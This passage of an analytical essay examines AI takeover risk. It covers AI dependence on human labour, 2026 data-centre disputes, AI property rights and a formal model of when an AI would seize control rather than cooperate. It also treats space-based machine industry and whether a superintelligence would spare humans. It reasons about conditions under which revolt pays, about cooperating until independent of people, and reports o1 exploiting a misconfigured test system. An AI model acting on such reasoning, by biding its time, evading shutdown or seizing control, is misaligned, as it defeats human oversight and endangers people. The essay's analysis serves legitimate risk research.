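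Lee's pessimism comes partly from watching other robots. Six years ago he wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere, and they still aren't. He expects companies to keep buying specialized machines that do 95 to 99% of a job and to hire a person for the rest. The remaining work could be hard to eliminate because it is spread across many places, and a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone at that mine.

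Lee and Cotra also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee suggests that if every worker in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI systems to do this work by then because it is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Trial and error could be slow, because an advanced chip spends around three months in the factory and an early mistake may not show up until much later, although engineers can test single steps more quickly.

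Cotra also thinks a very capable AI might skip humanoid robots and design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. This is the most speculative part of the debate. Lee doubts that greater intelligence would lead to such machines quickly. If he is right, robots are the only route likely to matter in the next ten years.

AI Impacts argues that an AI preparing to live without people would be easy to catch, since it would have to practise making chips and running a power grid. But it may be able to practise these openly.

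Chipmakers, mining companies and utilities all want to save labour, and they would tell their investors about it. People might knowingly fund every step as machines take over the work of the whole supply chain.

Any shift away from dependence on human industry is likely to be gradual. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* (Potapov, 2026) describes a machine industry in space that gets bulk materials locally but still imports precision parts from Earth, and calls this dependence "neither binary nor permanent". Machines on Earth might likewise make their own steel and solar panels long before they could make a lithography machine.

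AI systems' dependence on people doesn't protect everyone, even while it lasts. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. Thirty million would be less than 0.4% of the world's population. The real number is larger, because miners and engineers need farmers, doctors and teachers, but it is still well below eight billion.

Cotra thinks the danger begins before the number of people an AI needs reaches zero. Once a few thousand are enough, an AI could coerce them or find volunteers. If the number halved every year, it would fall from 30 million to about 1,000 in 15 years. Lee imagines a society that people no longer run, where an AI uses cameras and earpieces to direct the workers it still needs. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace those workers, but he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

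### Who objects, and who decides

For now people can refuse to build data centres, and in 2026 many did. *Q1 2026* (2026), by the research group Data Center Watch, reports that local opposition in the United States blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March, roughly matching the whole of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives the group's figures for the next three months. These counts include delayed projects that may still go ahead. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by the end of March, according to Fortune (2026).

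The disputes are usually between a technology company or developer and residents, and who decides depends on the issue. Utilities and state regulators decide who pays for new power lines. One resident quoted in Fortune expects the bill to go to "the consumers of the utility". In Louisiana, Meta signed an agreement with the utility Entergy for 7 gigawatts, and Entergy claims that Meta's payments will save other customers $20 billion over 20 years.

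Sometimes a company acts before anyone else can decide. Tom's Hardware reports that one data centre project used 29 million gallons of water in 15 months before neighbours noticed low water pressure. That is about 240,000 litres a day, roughly what 800 Americans use at home. In Mississippi, Elon Musk's AI company powered its Colossus 2 data centre with 59 unpermitted gas turbines, and people in nearby, mostly Black communities breathed the exhaust.

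Disputes over land and noise mostly go to city and county governments, and sometimes directly to voters. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that 40 of the results favoured restrictions or opposed development. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had announced a statewide moratorium on new very large data centres.

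### The Texas pause

On 3 August, Texas governor Greg Abbott told electricity regulators and ERCOT, which operates the state's main grid, to audit every data centre seeking a connection and to approve no more until they had finished. Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers*, 2026). The grid's record demand was 91 gigawatts (Casper, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*, 2026).

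Most of those data centres may never be built. Kern notes that the chair of the utility commission expects much of the demand not to arrive, and that state law now makes developers disclose duplicate requests. The regulators knew very little about the projects. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that only 28 of 377 data centre firms answered when the regulators earlier asked about their water and power use.

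Projects that brought their own power didn't need a grid connection, so the August order didn't cover them. On 21 September Abbott went further and told the state's environmental agency to issue no permits for data centre projects. Some construction permits still went through the agency's automated filing system after that order, but two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, noticed within weeks, in October. The agency then suspended 17 approvals and went back to paper applications.

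Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had accused data centres of "guzzling up all our water" and promised a moratorium until the legislature passed new protections. Ten days later, his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information about effects on communities. The agency was processing permits again by 16 November.

One of the first approvals went to SpaceX, which plans a $24 billion data centre at Starbase, near the Mexican border. The permit covers a gas-fired power station with 35 turbines producing about 750 megawatts. Activists in Cameron County had protested that this and other data centres in the Rio Grande Valley would "use up water" and raise energy bills, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The state agency decided on the permit, and the governor's office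 decided when the agency could resume issuing permits. Residents who wanted their city to object would have had little hope, because SpaceX employees voted to create the city of Starbase in 2025. Public Citizen called on the agency's commissioners to resign for issuing permits before anyone had seen the audit results.

The audit that new grid connections depended on was still unfinished on 3 December. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of the projects had answered ERCOT's questions, but only six of more than 400 had agreed to make their answers public. ERCOT planned to finish by 10 December and present its findings a week later. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January. If her moratorium covers only new permits, it won't affect the projects already under construction, which total roughly 25 gigawatts (Zeitlin, *What a Bluer Texas Means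 for Energy and Data Centers*).

### Ordinary politics or displacement?

All the parties to these disputes were human, and no AI asked for the water or applied for the permits. Residents would probably object to 35 gas turbines whatever the electricity was for, and the timing of the Texas pause had more to do with an election than with any AI's preferences. Texas also requires large new users to accept being cut off in an emergency, so homes take priority over data centres when power runs short.

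Computing could still displace people without any AI wanting it to. Rollo's *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat* describes AI as the latest product of an economy that has already pushed most wild animals to the margins. As in the production web, each owner has a good business reason to buy land, power and water, and people who can't pay as much get less.

Rents in Abilene have risen by nearly 50%, most likely because thousands of builders needed somewhere to live. If so, builders rather than servers displaced residents, and rents should ease when the builders leave. Water and air are clearer examples of AI's needs conflicting with people's. A data centre that cools by evaporation needs water for as long as it runs, and its turbines produce exhaust for as long as they power it. These effects are local and fall far short of making a region unlivable.

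Opposition may also move data centres instead of preventing them. Large technology companies still expected to invest about $745 billion in 2026, and a developer who can't get a grid connection can build a gas plant. If every town refuses and total computing keeps growing anyway, it will be harder to call this ordinary local politics. But so far the demand comes from people and businesses that want to use AI, and the people who lose out can vote against data centres. The disputes are good evidence that people will resist when computing takes something they need, but not that AI systems have an interest in taking it.

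### Letting AIs own things

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose bringing AI systems into these institutions by letting those that pursue their own goals hold property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. At present, everything an AI earns belongs to its owner, so an AI with goals its owner doesn't share can get resources for them only by deception or theft. With property rights, an AI that wanted to prove theorems could do a hospital's accounts and spend its fee on computing time. Both sides would gain, which would give them a reason to keep trading.

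Salib and Goldstein think letting AIs make enforceable contracts would be more dependable than promising not to shut them down, because people would profit from keeping their side of a contract. It would also give AIs a reason to preserve the courts, which weak AIs might need for protection against stronger ones. But a misaligned AI could use what it earns legally to become powerful enough to ignore the courts.

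Trade also protects people only while they have something to offer. The usual answer is that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, a principle called comparative advantage, but this doesn't guarantee that both earn enough to live on. Suppose a robot does in one hour what takes a person ten. If robots are scarce and an hour of a robot's time is worth $200 in other work, an AI would pay a person up to $20 an hour to free the robot. As factories build more robots, the value of that hour falls towards the cost of providing it. If it falls to $2, the person can earn at most 20 cents an hour.

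People would have property as well as labour. The law that let an AI keep its chips would also let a farmer keep her field, and this is probably better protection than a wage. But it doesn't protect people who own no land, and landowners can sell. A sunny hectare already earns far more from solar power than from wheat, and AIs with money would be additional buyers. Every sale could be voluntary and legal, but the people who used to eat the wheat would have no say.

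A government could forbid such sales, much as towns now refuse data centres. The farmland would then be safe because people had voted to protect it, whether or not they still had anything to sell.

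## Would capable AIs do better to cooperate, fight or leave Earth?

A law that protects farmland works only if AIs obey it. An AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would obey only if it expected to gain more by obeying than by seizing control. In January 2026 Saklakov, whose model of an AI with an off switch was discussed earlier, published formulas for comparing the two options.

In the formulas, r is the AI's reward for each step it is running, and p is the chance in each step that people shut it down permanently. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step the AI waits for it. Seizing control uses up one step and subtracts a further amount C from the AI's total reward, but afterwards nobody can shut the AI down.

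An AI that cooperates is still running after t steps with probability (1 − p)ᵗ, and it values the reward from that step at γᵗr. Adding up all the steps gives the value of cooperating:

V(cooperate) = r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

An AI that seizes control at once gets nothing in the first step and pays C, but collects every later reward:

V(seize) = −C + γr / (1 − γ)

The confrontation incentive is the value of seizing control minus the value of cooperating. In the earlier example, where γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, cooperating is worth 50.25r and seizing control is worth 99r − C, so the incentive is positive when C is below 48.75r. An AI that gains by seizing control has no reason to wait, because waiting risks a shutdown.

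The table gives the highest value of C at which the AI would still benefit overall from seizing control. "Never" means it wouldn't benefit even if C were zero, because it would lose more from the wasted step than it gained in safety.

| Discount factor γ | 10% chance of shutdown per step | 1% chance | 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.7r | Never | Never |
| 0.99 | 89.8r | 48.75r | 8r |
| 0.999 | 989r | 908r | 499r |

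For an AI with γ = 0.99, cutting the chance of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% lowers the threshold from 48.75r to about 8r. The same cut does much less to restrain a more patient AI. Saklakov's formulas show that an impatient misaligned AI often wouldn't have an incentive to seize control, although he claims that almost every misaligned AI would.

The length of a step also matters, and the model doesn't define it. If a step is a day, an AI with γ = 0.99 gives a reward a year away less than 3% of the weight it gives the same reward today. A 1% risk of shutdown per step likewise adds up to a 97% chance of shutdown within the year. If a step is a year, the same AI plans about a century ahead. So a discount factor close to 1 doesn't by itself make an AI far-sighted.

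Saklakov then considers what happens if people can strike first. He argues that if the AI's incentive is zero or positive and everyone knows it, stable peace is impossible. People would expect an attack and shut the AI down, so the AI would have nothing to lose by fighting. If the incentive is negative, each side can safely leave the other alone.

Overseers' fear could also create the incentive to fight. Suppose seizing control would lose an AI 20r. At a 0.1% risk of shutdown, an AI with γ = 0.99 does better to cooperate. If nervous overseers raise the risk to 1%, the same AI does better to fight. If overseers could recognize bad behaviour, they could avoid this by shutting AIs down only for that, since a cooperative AI would then face little risk of shutdown.

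People would also have trouble measuring the incentive. Saklakov notes that nobody knows a fast general method for finding the best plan in a world an AI can only partly observe. But people may not need the exact answer. An AI with γ = 0.99 can never gain more than 99r by seizing control, so it would be enough to show that it would lose more than that by trying.

### Failure, rivals and spare parts

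*Superintelligence* and other classic accounts of AI risk often come close to Saklakov's assumption that an attempt to seize control always succeeds. According to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, these accounts depend heavily on AIs being able to take over the world very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, the AI's choice is much more complicated.

His model also has only one AI. If there are rivals, seizing control from people might not make an AI safe. Suppose doing so replaces a 1% risk per step of being shut down by people with a 1% risk per step of being destroyed by another AI. With γ = 0.99, seizing control is worth 49.75r − C and cooperating is worth 50.25r, so the AI would do worse by seizing control even if C were zero. Saklakov leaves the case of several AIs to future work, but he conjectures that a single AI with an incentive to seize control could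 destabilize all the others. The gain from a revolt would also depend on any alliances among the AIs.

The most important omission here is dependence on people. In the model, the AI's reward after seizing control is still r per step, as if power stations and chip factories carried on without their workers. We can extend the model by supposing that the reward falls to a fraction f of what it was. Seizing control is then worth 99fr − C, so even if it costs nothing else, it pays only when

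f > 50.25 / 99 ≈ 0.51

An AI whose output would fall by half therefore does better to cooperate. If the AI also risks being destroyed in the attempt, we can multiply f by its chance of success. An AI with an 80% chance of success that would keep 60% of its output gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which is below the 51% needed. If people rarely shut AIs down, with p = 0.001, that threshold rises to 92%.

If an AI seized control today, the share of output it kept, f, would fall close to zero once the servers wore out, because AIs need people to make power and chips. As machines take over that work, f will rise. Dependence on people also deters a patient AI less. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999 and a 1% risk of shutdown each period, an AI could gain by seizing control even if it lost 90% of its output.

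An AI could also seize control without needing people to keep the chip factories running, if it could restart production soon enough and its existing hardware lasted until then. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, it could go without any reward for another 67 steps after seizing control and still come out ahead, as long as its output then returned to normal. If each step is a month, that is about five and a half years, roughly as long as operators keep a server.

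### Building an industry somewhere else

Potapov uses Saklakov's model to argue that AIs have a third choice besides fighting or cooperating under human control forever. They could cooperate for now, use Earth's industry to build a machine economy in space, and gradually stop depending on people. Since machines don't need a habitable planet, they could choose a site for its energy, materials or cooling.

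His example is Mars, though he doesn't claim it is the best place. Machines there could get carbon and oxygen from the carbon dioxide atmosphere, hydrogen from water ice, and metals from rock. Mars probably also has nuclear fuel. He thinks that with much better robots and planning, industry on Mars could stop relying on parts from Earth in several decades to a century.

Potapov argues that this possibility changes each part of the model:

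- The chance of shutdown, p, falls as more of the AI's hardware moves beyond people's reach.
- The cost of fighting, C, is high early on, because a conflict would cut off parts that the AI still has to import.
- The reward for cooperating, r, is also higher early on, because the AI can use Earth's factories.
- A patient AI, with γ close to 1, has more reason to avoid a fight that might end the whole project.

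He doesn't put numbers on this, but a simple case shows how it might work. Suppose an AI with γ = 0.99 needs 50 steps to become independent and faces a 1% risk of shutdown at each step, but no risk afterwards. Cooperating is then worth about 68.5r instead of 50.25r. Seizing control is better only if the AI loses less than about 30r in the process, down from 48.75r. Even if it loses nothing, it would have to keep at least 69% of its output afterwards for seizing control to be better.

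Near the end, the AI has even less reason to fight. With ten steps to go, cooperating is worth about 91r, so the AI would gain by seizing control only if it kept at least 92% of its output.

But people may be most frightened then. If they see that the AI will soon be beyond their control, they may shut it down while they still can. If the risk rises to 10% in each of those last ten steps, cooperating is worth only about 38r, and the AI gains by seizing control even if it loses 60% of its output. An AI that expected this might attack earlier.

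Potapov acknowledges that people may be unable to promise convincingly that they will keep cooperating, and that an AI may be unable to show that it won't exploit their trust. He hopes that a long period of cooperation would give people time to improve their oversight, and that they could make the AI's continued access to important parts depend on its good behaviour. He claims that an independent AI that could leave Earth would have fewer reasons to fight over it, but not that it would be kind or that being able to leave would solve the problem of alignment.

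Others expect machines to prefer space. In *On the Future* (2018), the astronomer Martin Rees suggests that they may not need an atmosphere and may like zero gravity, especially for building very large structures. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has long argued that most AIs will leave Earth because most resources are in space, noting that Earth's biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy.

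Timing is a problem for all these arguments. Potapov's space industry takes decades to build, and until it can grow by itself, machines have to expand on Earth. On Binder's estimates, solar farms could need all the world's barren land about 15 years after AI becomes able to do all the work. Machines planning to leave could still take farmland first. They might even take it sooner, because a bigger industry on Earth could launch more factories into space.

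### Data centres in orbit

People have already started moving computing into orbit for their own reasons. In May 2025 the Chinese company ADA Space launched 12 satellites designed to process data in orbit. In November the American start-up Starcloud launched one carrying an Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres. That month Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan for clusters of solar-powered satellites that carry its AI chips and exchange data by laser, and said it would launch two test satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data centre satellites. Nobody had yet put anything nearly as large as the Abilene campus into orbit.

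Space is cold, but that doesn't make cooling easy. As Zhu and Zhu point out, there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. A radiator at absolute temperature T gives off this much power per square metre from each side:

P = εσT⁴

Here σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and ε measures how well the surface radiates, with a maximum of 1. A good radiator has an ε of about 0.9. At 60 °C, or 333 kelvins, it gives off about 630 watts per square metre from each side, or 1,250 from both. A one-gigawatt data centre would need about 0.8 square kilometres of radiators at that temperature, or 1.3 square kilometres at 20 °C. Real radiators would have to be somewhat larger, because they also absorb heat from Earth and the Sun.

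A one-gigawatt data centre in space would require launching a lot of equipment. It would need around 14,000 times the cooling capacity of the International Space Station's main system, which can get rid of about 70 kilowatts. Its solar panels would be even larger than the cooling equipment, covering about 3.3 square kilometres if they turned 22% of sunlight into electricity. A solar farm in a sunny place on Earth would need about 100 square kilometres of land to produce the same average power.

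Zhu and Zhu add that launches release heat on Earth, so an orbital data centre has to run for a while before it offsets that heat. This probably wouldn't take very long. If a one-gigawatt data centre weighs 10,000 tonnes, and a rocket burns 1,000 tonnes of methane for every 100 tonnes it puts into orbit, the launches would release about 5 × 10¹⁵ joules. A data centre of that size on the ground gives off as much heat in two months. The rockets' carbon dioxide would trap heat for much longer.

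Moving data centres to orbit could relieve pressure on land and water, but it wouldn't make AIs independent. People would still build the chips on Earth and launch them, and a chip that failed in orbit would be much harder to replace than one on the ground. The important step for Potapov's purposes would be a chip factory or a mine in space, which is far more difficult to build than a satellite full of servers.

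### A little sunlight

Even if AIs did leave, they might still use Earth's share of sunlight. Schmidhuber's billionth is a reason for them to go elsewhere, but not to leave Earth alone, as Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2024 in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson shell. It would have to leave a gap in the shell to keep Earth alive.

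From the Sun, Earth's disc covers only a tiny part of the sky. Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres and its distance from the Sun is about 150 million, so the share of sunlight it receives is

(6,400)² / (4 × (150,000,000)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky compares the gap to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but being able to afford something isn't a reason to pay for it. If the AI did care about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, since eight billion human bodies need only about 800 gigawatts.

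Trade wouldn't necessarily help either. People would have to offer something worth more to the AI than the sunlight, and comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that they could. Yudkowsky observes that a horse's work isn't always worth the hay it needs to live.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the solar system's size is enough to protect people, but it depends on at least one superintelligence wanting all the sunlight. Yudkowsky argues that companies will keep building more determined AIs because such AIs solve harder problems and make more money. His example is OpenAI's o1, which was supposed to break into a program in a security test. The program had failed to start, so o1 found a badly configured part of the test system and started a new copy of the program that printed the answer.

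The agents that attacked Hugging Face were at least as persistent. But persisting at a task is different from seeking ever more resources. Once o1 had the answer, it didn't need the test system anymore. Yudkowsky replies that an AI with many different wants would probably have at least one that it could always satisfy a bit better with more energy, and that even a lazy AI might build a successor that isn't lazy. He offers these as sketches of a more technical argument and doesn't prove them.

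A Dyson shell would also come very late. Data centres' 2025 power use would have to double nearly 53 times to match the Sun's output of about 3.8 × 10¹⁴ terawatts (TW). After only 16 doublings, waste heat could warm Earth by six degrees. Whether people survived would therefore depend first on how machines expanded on Earth, and only much later on whether the shell had a gap.

### What sparing people would cost

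An AI that wanted to expand into space as fast as possible would start with the factories it already had on Earth, and keeping the planet livable would slow it down. In a comment on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano says he thinks the by-products of rapid industrialization are a much more important and plausible danger than a Dyson shell. He guesses that avoiding them would delay an AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year.

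Christiano doesn't derive the one-month delay, but we can estimate the growth rate it implies. Suppose an AI would normally build up to 3,500 TW on Earth before moving most of its growth into space, but had to stop at 280 TW, the limit for solar farms on barren land, to spare people. It would then start growing in space about 3.6 doublings behind. That would be a delay of 25 days if its industry doubled every week, or about seven years if it doubled every two years.

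Either delay would be trivial to an AI that cared equally about all future resources. Because the universe is expanding, roughly a sixth of the galaxies that spacecraft could still reach move out of reach every billion years. A month's delay would therefore lose about one part in 70 billion of those resources, and seven years about one part in 850 million.

Such an AI would lose far less by permanently giving up Earth's share of sunlight than by a month's delay, because the Sun is just one of more than 10²⁰ stars it could reach. An AI that was going to stay in the solar system would lose about 27 times as much by giving up that sunlight as by the delay, since a month is only about one part in 60 billion of the Sun's remaining lifetime.

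Christiano argues that when sparing people would take so few resources, even a very slight concern for them could be enough for an AI to do it. A trillionth of human income is about $100 a year, and people spend much more than that on protecting the environment, helping strangers and honouring gods they don't believe in. An AI trained on human writing might pick up a similar concern. He thinks an AI takeover would probably have around a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but mostly for reasons other than complete indifference.

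How much an AI loses by sparing people depends on how patient it is, though. If the AI in Saklakov's example values each month 1% less than the one before, a month's delay reduces the value of everything it hopes to gain by 1%. To accept that loss, it would have to care about people hundreds of millions of times more than an AI that lost only one part in 70 billion. A patient AI has more reason to seize control, but it loses less by sparing people afterwards.

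### Is slight concern enough?

Soares's essay is about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Besides wanting Earth's resources, such an AI would have a reason to kill people, because they had built one superintelligence and might build another. One commenter replied that assigning several AI guards to every person would use very little of the AI's resources. That is plausible for an AI already in full control, but a weaker one might find it easier to kill people than to watch them.

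Soares accepts that an AI might care slightly about something resembling people. But he thinks getting it to care about people themselves, even a tiny bit, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He expects an AI that cared slightly about something like people would be more likely to build an improved imitation of us. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature but decide to remove the suffering of wild animals. They might change nature so much that little of the original was left.

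In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that sparing people would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and reduce its eventual resources by much less than a billionth. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that AIs would have at least some small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. Together, these estimates give roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is sufficient.

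Greenblatt also considers deaths during the takeover and AIs that actively want to harm people. Overall, he guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all living people would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. He describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight.

Part of the motive in his estimate comes from trade, since other powerful beings, such as aliens the AI met later, might pay it to keep people alive. Soares thinks it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but this would hardly count as leaving people alone. One reader of Greenblatt's notes gives only a 10 to 15% chance that an AI would have even a slight reason to care, and most of that comes from possible trade with aliens, which nobody has ever observed.

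A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raises a better objection, that you may care slightly about something and still spend nothing on it. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, you buy only peaches rather than making apples 1% of your shopping. An AI that slightly preferred a living Earth to a dead one might similarly prefer another galaxy to both, even if it already had billions of galaxies.

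Greenblatt replies that he means a willingness to give up a little, and he agrees that an AI interested only in the final arrangement of matter might not have it. But people often do, and hardly anyone would kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, even if they wanted to do as much good as possible. So the disagreement is mostly about what kind of goals training would produce, and the fact that an AI would lose little by sparing people can't settle that. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, which lists the main essays in this debate, calls the question "unresolved".

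An AI that cares about people might still fail to protect them if it is competing with another AI. Suppose two AIs are racing to expand and only one pauses for a month to protect Earth. If their industries double every year, the one that paused ends up about 6% smaller than its rival. If they double every week, it ends up about one-twentieth the size. Most of this disadvantage would disappear if both paused. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover. Soares thinks a long fight over resources is less likely because he expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly.

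Finally, an AI could keep people alive without preserving Earth. Greenblatt notes that it might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run their minds as software. He thinks preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, but a shelter would take even less. An AI that cared only very slightly about people might therefore choose the shelter and let human habitat be destroyed.
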